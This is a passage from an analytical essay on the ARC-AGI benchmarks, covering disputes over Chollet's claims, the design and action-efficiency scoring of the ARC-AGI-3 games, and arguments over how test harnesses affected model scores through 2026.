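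Chollet and Knoop can answer that it doesn't matter where the behaviour came from. GPT-4 answered at once, while o3, even in its lower-compute setting, spent hundreds of thousands of tokens working on the particular puzzle, which is the difference they had been pointing to. This answer preserves the claim about adaptation but weakens the advice that went with it, because if reinforcement learning on chains of thought counts as the "new idea" that AGI needed, the next new idea might also be an old technique on a bigger budget.

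In its June 2025 post ARC Prize tried to separate the ingredients. It described three techniques that companies use under the name of chain of thought:

- letting the model reason in one long stream
- recombining pieces of reasoning, for example by grading steps and backtracking
- running many separate attempts and taking a vote

A developer can get more out of the first and the last by paying for more tokens. Only recombination resembles the program search Chollet wanted, and ARC Prize conceded that nobody outside the companies could be sure which systems used it. The public evidence therefore can't show whether o3 proved his particular idea right or only showed that thinking for longer helps.

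Chollet and Knoop's second claim was that reasoning models would fall short too. In December 2024, Chollet forecast that o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with high compute, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. Six months later, when every model it had tested had scored below 9%, ARC Prize said it could now state "very confidently" that "we still need new ideas for AGI".

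This is the old argument with "reasoning models" in place of "larger pretrained models", and it held up worse. GPT-5.2 reached 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2 that December, and several models passed 84% in the first half of 2026. No developer had announced a fundamentally new kind of system. Unless the companies had unpublished ideas or ARC-AGI-2 had stopped measuring what Chollet designed it to measure, confidence in the argument was misplaced. Low scores at a benchmark's release are poor grounds for such confidence anyway when the designers have picked tasks that current systems fail.

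The two claims lead to different predictions about a new benchmark. If adaptation is what matters, plain pretrained models should stay near zero whatever their size, and systems that adapt to each task should score higher. If current forms of adaptation are also insufficient, reasoning models should stop improving too, until someone invents a new method. The first prediction becomes harder to test as developers add reasoning training to most of their leading models.

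### Skill that developers bought

Other critics rejected the second premise. They thought ARC had measured learning efficiency, or come close, until developers found a way to raise scores by spending more money.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that scaling would not be enough and that neural networks needed to be combined with explicit symbolic methods. After the o3 announcement, he objected that OpenAI had trained the model on hundreds of public ARC tasks, practice that people don't need. Melanie Mitchell raised a milder version of this objection in her post on o3, where she thought a solver shouldn't need much training specific to the puzzles. She also wanted to see whether such systems could handle variants of the same tasks, or the same concepts outside ARC. Pfister and Jud attributed o3's score to stored knowledge and massive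 trial and error.

Knoop and Chollet have moved part of the way toward this view. ARC Prize warned in June 2025 that a solver's owner can "buy" accuracy with test-time computation, so "Naked accuracy scores are marketing, not science." More damagingly, Knoop wrote in his December review of the year (ARC Prize, 2025) that he believed training on public puzzles was now inflating scores on the hidden ones in both versions of ARC, though he couldn't say by how much.

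The claim that o3 showed real adaptation in 2024 is consistent with the claim that ARC scores were inflated a year later. Chollet and colleagues attribute the change to the models' progress, since a reasoning model can apply what it has practised to puzzles it hasn't seen. But by this explanation, the inflated scores came partly from the ability that ARC was supposed to detect.

By June 2025, ARC Prize listed the released version of o3 at 60.8% on ARC-AGI-1, at $0.50 per task. That was 50 points higher than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI said it had not trained this version of o3 directly on ARC. The gap is therefore hard to explain by practice on the benchmark or heavy spending. Exposure to ARC puzzles on the web probably doesn't explain it either, since both models had presumably seen them.

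If ARC is a bad test, its low scores from 2019 to 2024 were not evidence against scaling, so critics who relied on those scores can't consistently dismiss the test as soon as machines pass it. They can reasonably reply that a system's failure on a test can be informative even if a pass would not be.

As an invented example, suppose that systems that can handle unfamiliar tasks pass ARC 95% of the time, and systems that can't pass 10% of the time. Systems without the ability are then 18 times as likely to fail (0.90/0.05), and systems with it are 9.5 times as likely to pass (0.95/0.10). If targeted practice raises the pass rate of systems without the ability to 80%, a pass is almost no evidence of the ability, because systems with it are only 1.2 times as likely to pass (0.95/0.80). A failure is still evidence against the ability, because systems without it are four times as likely to fail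 (0.20/0.05).

A failure is strong evidence that a system lacks the ability only if systems with the ability rarely fail. If half of the able systems failed because they misread large grids, a failure in the original case would be only 1.8 times as likely from a system without the ability as from one with it. Bober-Irizar's findings about grid size suggest that something like this happened to the older models. The low scores therefore still support the sceptics, but less strongly than they claimed in 2024.

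People who think developers achieved the score by practising on similar tasks should expect every model to do badly at first on a benchmark with a new format, however well it did on ARC-AGI-2. They should expect scores to rise quickly once developers have public examples to practise on, and to rise most for the developers who practise most. They should also expect most of the gains to disappear when someone tests the same abilities in another form, as Mitchell suggested.

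A low start and a quick rise would therefore fit this interpretation and the pro-scaling one equally well. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 followed that pattern. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores under 1% for both models, while in ARC Prize's September 2026 test, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. Distinguishing between the two interpretations requires knowing what the developers trained on and whether the improvement shows up elsewhere.

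### Whether ARC Prize moved the goalposts

Within fifteen months of o3's result, ARC Prize released two new versions of its benchmark, and each time said that AGI had not arrived. This looks a lot like the habit McCorduck complained of, in which critics decide that whatever a machine has just done wasn't thinking after all.

The record before o3 mostly supports Chollet. In his 2019 paper, he listed ARC's weaknesses and said he would have preferred an interactive test, which ARC-AGI-3 became. Work on ARC-AGI-2 began in late 2021 (according to Chollet and colleagues) or 2022 (according to the o3 post), years before a model came close to solving the first version. In September 2024, while discussing o1, ARC Prize wrote that brute force with "zero AI" could solve at least half of ARC. ARC Prize's list of posts dates its technical report on the 2024 contest, which covered several of the benchmark's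 flaws, to 6 December, two weeks before o3. In the o3 post, Chollet wrote that ARC is "not an acid test for AGI" and that he and his colleagues had said so dozens of times that year.

Chollet and ARC Prize also gave credit when a machine did well. Chollet wrote that o3 fixed "the fundamental limitation of the LLM paradigm", and ARC Prize later said systems like it had gone from "zero to one" in fluid intelligence. These concessions make it less likely that they were simply changing the standard whenever a machine met it.

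Still, the 2022 plan for a successor didn't settle everything that went into it. The list of changes that ARC Prize published with ARC-AGI-2 includes new tasks designed to challenge reasoning systems, based on a study of how those systems fail. The grand prize also became harder to win. In December 2024 ARC Prize promised to keep its contest going until someone produced an efficient, open-source solution scoring 85%. Three months later it switched to the harder puzzles and kept the 85% target, though it had announced the switch in advance.

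It is less clear whether judging scores by cost was a new standard. The o3 post required every reported score to include efficiency, just when a machine had scored well at a cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle. Chollet's 2019 formula doesn't count computation. But the contests had always limited computing power, the public leaderboard already had a $10,000 cap, and his paper had mentioned that computation could be added.

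Chollet answers that the goal was never a score on a particular test. He wrote in the o3 post that AGI will be here when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard, releasing a new version after each success is how the measurement works, and Chollet and colleagues describe it as their method. The standard is reasonable, but it is much easier to show that it hasn't been met than that it has. One such task is enough to show that AGI hasn't arrived, and Chollet doesn't say how long designers must search without finding one before concluding that it has. "Easy" is also somewhat imprecise, since people take several times longer to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle than one from the first set.

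Who applies the standard also matters. Aguilera Briones recommends asking of any definition of AGI who wrote it, who certifies results under it, who may revise it and who gains from the verdict. ARC Prize writes the puzzles, verifies the scores and decides when to replace the puzzles. Its founders also started a company, Ndea, to build systems that combine neural networks with program search, so they have a stake in the view that today's models lack something. OpenAI has a much larger stake in the opposite view. As Aguilera Briones says, a criterion isn't false just because its author has a stake in it. Outsiders can check some of ARC Prize's claims by trying the public puzzles.

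The charge applies better to the forecasts than to the benchmarks. After ARC-AGI-2 scores rose without any announced breakthrough, much the same claim, that AGI needs new ideas, was made about the next version. In December 2025 Knoop wrote for ARC Prize that he thought ARC-AGI-3 "will require new ideas". He gave one example of an idea that AGI still needs, a way to separate knowledge from reasoning, but he didn't say what would count as solving the benchmark without a new idea.

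## ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning games without instructions

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. It replaces the grid puzzles with small turn-based games. Players get no demonstrations and no explanation of the rules, the controls or how to win, so they have to collect information by acting, and ARC Prize counts their actions.

### The opening of one game

Each game uses a 64-by-64 grid of cells with 16 possible colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. A program picks from numbered actions and, as *Sensi* (2026) points out, isn't told what they do. People start out much the same way. The start screen of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Game*, an early version of the public game ft09, reads: "You need to play the game to discover controls, rules, and goal."

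The board in ft09 consists of coloured tiles, some of them small and patterned. A player might begin by clicking on a few tiles to see which ones change colour, which ARC Prize calls exploration. The player then has to work out what the patterns are for. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports that the patterns specify which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. Finding a rule like this, which predicts how the game behaves, is modelling. Nobody tells the player that obeying the patterns wins the level, so the player also has to guess what to aim for, which is goal-setting. The last ability, planning and execution, here means choosing clicks that satisfy every pattern and changing the plan if the level doesn't end.

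The static puzzles mostly tested modelling, since they supplied the information and the goal was always to draw the right output grid.

Ten people tried the released version of ft09 without having seen it before. Four finished all six levels, and two never got past the first, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

### Building and testing the games

The designers limited the games to Core Knowledge and tried to avoid any resemblance to existing video games. They used no letters, numbers, pictures of familiar objects or conventions such as green for "go". Each game has at least six levels. The first works as a tutorial, and later ones add mechanics that the player must combine with earlier ones. In ls20, another public game, the player takes a symbol across a map to a target. As a player describes it in *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, the symbol's colour, shape and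 rotation must match the target's, and the player must get there before running out of energy.

The designers checked that two games were different enough by comparing programs that solve them. If one program could solve both games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. This comparison is a rough practical version of the relative complexity in Chollet's 2019 formula.

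The designers also worried that random play could win levels. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that the winner of an early contest was a small network that learned which actions change the screen. It completed 18 levels but used 255,964 actions. For the full release, the designers required that a random player win any level at most once in 10,000 attempts. They were more lenient with tutorials, and random play wins the first level of ls20 about once in 355 attempts.

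The benchmark has 135 games: 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private. ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one. ARC Prize believes that models had been trained heavily on puzzles like those in the first two versions, and the paper *ARC-AGI-3* notes that such training helps when the hidden tasks closely resemble the public ones. The designers therefore made the hidden games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics.

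ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Participants received around $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the launch results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The 100% means that at least two people solved each game, while the 0.26% comes from a formula that compares numbers of actions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* warned that people and machines were not scored on the same scale. In ARC Prize's data for the public games, which are the easier ones, people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts,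 or 42%.

### From actions to a score

Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE) starts with a single level. ARC Prize takes everyone who completed the level on their first play and ranks them by how few actions they used. The baseline $h$ is the middle person's count, or the slower of the middle two if the number of people is even. If the agent completes the level in $a$ actions, its score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\; \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

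ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives examples for a level where the human baseline is 10 actions. An agent that also uses 10 scores 100%, one that uses 20 scores 25%, and one that uses 100 scores 1%. An agent that doesn't complete the level scores zero.

The cap of 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. An agent reaches it by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. (The formula printed in the paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text and the scoring documentation both give 115% as the maximum.)

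Later levels count for more, because an agent may get through a tutorial by luck. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. For a game with $n$ levels, of which the agent completes the first $k$, the score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\; \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The first fraction is a ceiling, so an agent that completes four levels out of five can't score above 10/15, or 66.7%, however fast it is. The second fraction is the weighted average of the level scores. The final RHAE score is the average over all the games.

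Suppose that in a six-level game, where the weights add up to 21, an agent matches people on the first two levels, uses twice as many actions on the next two, and fails the fifth. Its score is

$$\frac{1(1)+2(1)+3(0.25)+4(0.25)}{21} = 22.6\%$$

even though it finished two-thirds of the levels.

ARC Prize also ends a model's run if it uses more than five times the human baseline on a level. In the example above, the agent that needed 100 actions would never finish, because ARC Prize would stop it after 50. The limit saves money, since a full test of a model can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible, because an agent at five times the baseline earns only 4% for the level anyway. That is true for the level itself, but the agent also can't attempt any later levels. An agent that would have played well after learning the controls very slowly would lose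 most of its score. The limit can also be tight at the start. People need fewer than five actions to finish the first level of the game vc33, so a model gets fewer than 25 to figure out the game.

### What changed in April 2026

At launch, the baseline was the second-best first-time player on each level, and the cap was 100%. The April revision of the paper moved the baseline to the middle player and raised the cap to 115%.

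ARC Prize gave two reasons. First, in at least one level, an early choice that the player had no way to judge could make the lowest action count impossible to reach, so a strict baseline partly rewarded luck. Second, under the old cap, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%.

Suppose five people complete a level in 10, 12, 16, 20 and 30 actions. The old baseline is 12 and the new one is 16, so an agent that takes 24 actions now scores 44% instead of 25%. ARC Prize put the overall gain at only half a percentage point for both humans and AI. Almost any change of baseline would look small for models that score near zero, but a model with middling scores could gain far more.

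The change does not affect levels that only two or three people completed, because second place is then also the middle place under ARC Prize's rule. In five of the 25 public games, this includes the final level, which carries the most weight.

The higher cap also lets an AI score 100% without matching the human baseline on every level. In a five-level game, an agent that earns 115% on each of the first four levels can use almost 20% more actions than people on the fifth and still get 100%. This contradicts ARC Prize's statement that 100% means the AI matched or beat the baseline on every level.

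### Actions, experience and priors

ARC Prize based RHAE on Chollet's 2019 definition. Counting actions is a sensible way to approximate experience, since the player learns about the game by acting. The number of attempts also matters outside games. In the Hacker News thread *ARC-AGI-3*, one commenter asked why it matters if an AI needs more tries than a person, as long as it gets the same result sooner. Another replied that they would rather have a surgeon who removes a tumour in one operation than one who needs ten.

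But RHAE doesn't separate the actions a player spends on learning from those the solution requires. For example, a level might take 8 actions for someone who already knows the rules. If people need 10 and an agent needs 14, people spent 2 actions on learning and the agent spent 6. The agent scores 51%. A longer level might take 40 actions for someone who knows the rules. If people need 42 and the agent needs 46, the agent again spent three times as many actions on learning as people did, but it scores 83%.

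Like the 2019 formula, RHAE doesn't count internal computation. A model may reason for an hour before each move, or work through thousands of possible moves in its chain of thought, and each move still counts as one action.

Unlike the 2019 formula, RHAE has no term for priors. ARC Prize gives the extreme example of a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, although its intelligence under the 2019 definition is zero. A model trained on thousands of similar games could likewise skip most of the exploration. ARC Prize tries to prevent this through the design of the hidden games, and it never reports scores on the public games on its official leaderboard. RHAE therefore measures learning efficiency only to the extent that the hidden games are unfamiliar to the model.

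### Objections to the scale

An X user called scaling01 objected at the launch that ARC Prize compared models with the second-best human rather than an average one, so an AI playing at an ordinary human level would score well below 100%. Chollet replied in the Hacker News thread that the baseline was "very achievable". He said the testers were regular people, many of them unemployed or under-employed, and that even the best of them used far more actions than necessary.

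Moving the baseline to the median player answers part of the objection, but that median leaves out people who gave up on the level. momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, complains that the paper never gives an average human score under its metric, and estimates from the paper's graphs that it lies between 40% and 80%. The public data allow a check, because the levels a person completed set a ceiling on that person's score. For the ten people who played ft09, the ceilings average 46%. Across the five public games that exactly ten people played, the average ceiling is 67%, and actual scores would be lower, since many players would have used more actions than the baseline. The $700,000 grand prize in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* requires 100%, well above what an average person would score.

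Critics also dislike the squaring. If three successive models finish every level using four times, twice and exactly the human number of actions, they score 6%, 25% and 100%. Each improvement halves the number of actions, but the first adds 19 points and the second adds 75. The weighting of later levels has a similar effect. scaling01 predicted that ARC Prize would present such a jump as proof that its benchmark had detected a breakthrough.

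Chollet replied that the metric is meant to discount brute force and reward progress on the harder levels. He added that it follows a standard measure from robot navigation, though that measure doesn't square the ratio. The paper argues that without squaring, an agent that needs twice as many actions as people would still get half the credit, which would make it hard to tell near-human play from much weaker play. Squaring is reasonable for a test of whether machines have caught up with people, but it makes the score a poor guide to how far behind they are. In a six-level game, an agent that matches people on the tutorial and then fails scores about 5%, and so does an agent that completes every level with 4.5 times as many actions as people. Reporting the number of completed levels alongside the score would distinguish the two.

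The remaining complaint is that people had more information than the models. ARC Prize says that both groups received the same prompt and list of available actions, and that neither had an informational advantage. The prompt tells the player to win and doesn't mention using few actions. But people saw a coloured picture, while critics in the Hacker News thread understood that models received the grid as structured text. One of them called eyesight a "harness" that only humans got to use. Chollet joked that robots could make the test fair by coming to the testing centre and using the keyboard and screen.

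The paper's more serious reply is that Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, through the same interface, when researchers added software that let it analyse earlier frames with Python code. The text evidently contained enough information to play well, although the software may have made that information much easier to use. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated five of the public games using short strings of text instead of grids. People took fewer steps than models in the original games, but not in these copies. The copies were not exact, because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial, but the result suggests that part of the human lead came from being able to see the board.

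## ARC-AGI-3 results in 2026 and the dispute over test conditions

Every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize released it in March 2026. On 3 September, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both tests used the same model and games but different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions.

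### From under 1% to 62.7%

The table shows how semi-private scores rose on ARC Prize's standard test. The March figures, which The Decoder lists, use the stricter human baseline that ARC Prize dropped in April.

| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.26% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
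| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, published in July, the newsletter writer Alberto found Sol's 7.8% both terrible and remarkable because it was far below what people manage but about 18 times the score of OpenAI's previous model. He added, half in jest, that models would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year if the trend continued.

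When the benchmark came out, scaling01 warned that squaring the action ratio could make steady progress look like a breakthrough. Scores seem to have risen mostly because models finished games they had previously failed, not because of the squaring. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level, which brought the total to six of the 25 public games.

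### How the early models failed

ARC Prize records each game along with the model's reasoning. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 of these replays. The staff wrote a correct strategy for every public game, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

Most often, a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key turned a container, and by its sixth that another dipped the container in paint. It never worked out that it could reproduce a target picture by turning the container the right way and then dipping it.

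The models also mistook the games for existing ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, in which the player carries a symbol to a matching target, as the arcade game Breakout. The designers had tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games, but a slight likeness was enough to make a model test the wrong things.

Winning a level didn't always help with the next one either. In ka59, Opus won the first level in 37 actions using the mistaken rule that a click teleported its character, because the level was forgiving enough for this to work. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

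ARC Prize noticed that Opus settled on a theory quickly and stuck to it when it was wrong, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but didn't commit to it. In ar25, GPT-5.5 identified a mirror effect, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

### What a model could remember between moves

Some of GPT-5.5's indecision may have come from the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) examines Sol's low score and reports that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but not the reasoning that had led to them.

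The harness also used rolling truncation, dropping the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A 64-by-64 grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, the model could see at most about 42 grids at a time. If it discovered on its tenth move what a key did, the evidence would be gone by about the fiftieth move.

OpenAI changed two settings. The first, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, so its reasoning from move 10 is still available on move 11. The second, compaction, summarizes the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. OpenAI says it trains its models to work this way and uses both settings in its own products.

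With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI ran this test itself and published only the combined effect, so we don't know how much each setting contributed. But the model and the games were the same, so the result is good evidence that the standard test had understated what Sol could do.

A model that has to interpret the game afresh on every move would probably keep changing its interpretation, as GPT-5.5 did. Forgetting explains Opus 4.7's mistakes less well, since it kept using bad theories.

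The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's new score of 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private games. Because the scores come from different sets, they don't show which model is better. It is also unclear which set is harder. The designers meant the hidden games to be harder, and Sol's standard scores (13.3% public, 7.8% semi-private) fit that, but ARC Prize describes the public games as harder in its current testing policy.

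### Astra in two harnesses

By September, ARC Prize was testing with two harnesses and labelling the results separately. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can write notes and keep them for the whole game, and it has to decide what to record. The Provider Adapter harness uses the features that a model's developer offers for managing long conversations. For Astra, these are retained reasoning, which ARC Prize can't read, and compaction.

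ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
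| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

With a score of 99.9%, Astra almost certainly finished every level of every semi-private game at this setting. A system that fails only the last level of a seven-level game loses a quarter of that game's score, which would lower the total over 55 games by nearly half a point. Astra lost only about a tenth of a point.

The higher-scoring runs also cost less. Among the public and semi-private cases that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took a little over a quarter of the time, presumably because Astra didn't have to keep relearning the game. Within each harness, the highest effort setting cost the least, perhaps because more reasoning led to fewer moves, each of which required a paid request.

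Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness even with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best score in the Standard harness. At that setting there should be little private reasoning to retain, so most of the gain probably came from keeping a better record of the game and of what the model wrote openly. ARC Prize doesn't explain why Astra did worse at "low" than at "none" in the Standard harness. Its policy is to use a single run instead of an average, so some of these differences may be luck.

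The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human participants about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. All twelve runs exceeded the testing policy's limit of $10,000 per run.

### Whether memory is part of the system

ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because a shared interface makes models from different companies comparable, and because it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. A generally intelligent system should be able to work out what it needs to write down.

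The second reason is weaker than the first. A person playing ARC-AGI-3 remembers her earlier reasoning. If an experimenter erased it from her memory after every move and left her with only a notepad, she might still win, but we wouldn't take her score as a measure of how fast she learns. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that it tries to give people and machines the same procedure, and the Provider Adapter harness comes closer to that in this respect.

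Chollet's 2019 definition also supports counting memory as part of the system, since his formula penalizes forgetting. A harness that deletes a model's reasoning after every move in effect tests a different, more forgetful system. The Standard harness therefore penalizes Astra partly for ARC Prize's decision to delete its reasoning.

Chollet accepted much of this in July. The Decoder reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general-purpose settings "that are available to all API users". (An API is the interface through which other companies' software uses a model.) He conceded that using different settings for different providers creates a parity problem, but thought this acceptable as long as ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost.

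TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter harness and Sol's from the standard one. The fairer comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large increase. Even those scores may not come from quite the same test conditions. OpenAI described the July harness as attaching notes to individual moves, while by September ARC Prize was describing notes that last the whole game. If ARC Prize improved the notes in between, a little of the increase is due to the harness.

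According to TNW, an assembled system earned the 99.9%, and any developer can use the same features. OpenAI is therefore selling both the system and the model, not only the model, as TNW concludes. The Provider Adapter score is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to use Astra for unfamiliar work. Only the Standard scores are suitable for ranking Astra against Opus 5 until ARC Prize tests both models with their own developers' features.

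### Harnesses that contain the answer

A harness that includes somebody's knowledge of the games is much harder to defend. Researchers at Duke University wrote software by hand that helped Claude Opus 4.6 score 97.1% on a game they knew. With the same software, Opus scored 0% on an unfamiliar game, as The Decoder reported in March. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus also scored 0% on that second game without the software, so the software made no difference there. Two games are a very small sample, but they show why a score on familiar games can't substitute for a score on hidden ones.

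ARC Prize made the same point with its own entry on its community leaderboard, a "Human Intelligence Harness" that scored 95.3% on the public games in April, when the best models on their own scored below 1%. The copy of the leaderboard in ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* also lists OpenClaw, an agent program with memory and the ability to run code, at 5.2% in May. Memory and tools evidently weren't enough at that time. They amplify what the model can already do, much as search did for GPT-4o in 2024.

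By late summer, several developers had cleared the public set. TNW mentions that Nvidia built a harness with which Claude Opus 5 completed every level, presumably of the public games, since outsiders can't access the hidden ones. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels of the 25 public games. Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42% using manuals that the GPT-5.6 agent had written.

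Bedi, whose company Agno makes software for building agents, finds the second result more interesting. It may be more interesting as a demonstration of how models can pass on what they learn, but it is close to worthless as a test of intelligence in Chollet's sense, because a player who starts with a manual has most of the solution among its priors.

Another harness, PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run code. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then others for combat and for predicting the patrols' movements, and one more to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize cautions that human testers had no such tools. Still, nobody gave Astra these programs, and in Chollet's terms they are skill programs and Astra is the system that produced them.

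### Notes and actions

Even without tools, Astra kept notes in a shorthand it invented for each game. In s5i5, the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms by clicking on controls. One of Astra's notes reads "14+=(59,11)", meaning that a click at column 59, row 11 lengthens the mechanism of colour 14. Another is the three-step plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models but thought Astra's were unusually precise. The notes connect an action to its effect and the effect to a plan, a step that Opus 4.7 repeatedly missed in the spring replays.

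A model could solve a ConceptARC puzzle one way and explain it another, so the rules it stated had to be treated with care. This is less of a concern with the notes in the Standard harness, because private reasoning isn't kept between moves and an earlier insight can affect a later move mainly through the notes.

At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline leaves out people who gave up on a level, so this compares Astra only with successful players.

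ARC Prize found that models tend either to misunderstand a game or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people do. Before the launch, it had thought that an AI might solve the games but would need much more exploration than people.

It is less clear how much this reflects learning. The human testers could earn a bonus for finishing games but had no reason to save moves. Clicking on something to see what happens is quick, so a sensible person will often do that before thinking hard. Astra could reason at length before each move without affecting its score, so it might have saved moves by planning shorter routes, even on levels where it explored as much as a person would.

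OpenAI calculates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games without the Provider Adapter, so it may already have outperformed ordinary players, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of games differ.

### Practice on the new format

ARC-AGI-3's public games had been available since March, and an early version since the summer of 2025. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format was public. The company could therefore have trained the model on similar games, for example by rewarding exploration and recovery from mistakes. Anthropic hasn't said whether it did.

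The best evidence on this comes from Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, statistically tied with Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, although it led Anthropic's Fable models by about ten points on ARC-AGI-3. Its gain over Opus 4.8 was also much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

On a Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, so it can't have learned them by playing that game. On a game that combined its rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on this kind of game, but Witness results can't establish what data Anthropic used. Witness is also only one private benchmark, and no comparable result for Astra has appeared. If Astra had trained on many such games, some of its action efficiency would come from priors, which RHAE doesn't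 discount.

### OpenAI's claim to AGI

At a news conference the day Astra launched, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back in a few years would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time, "and I think it might be about this model." Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes both him and ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, who called Astra the best model his organization had tested and "a meaningful step change".

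ARC Prize celebrated the result but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, and Mike Knoop added that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Its reason was that, unlike the real world, the games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. By one measure, Astra met the efficiency part of that standard on 55 small games, but those games hardly test the "any skill" part.

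ARC Prize had already said when it launched the benchmark that saturating it would not prove AGI, though its publicity was sometimes bolder. In April, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* described the benchmark as a kind of alarm and reported Chollet's view that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI. Astra's improvement was very rapid, so Chollet's view implies that the model is real progress. ARC Prize's comments on Astra are consistent with that.

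OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, so even a perfect score on puzzle games could not show that a model meets that definition. EconoTimes (2026), reporting on Astra's two scores, notes that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks.

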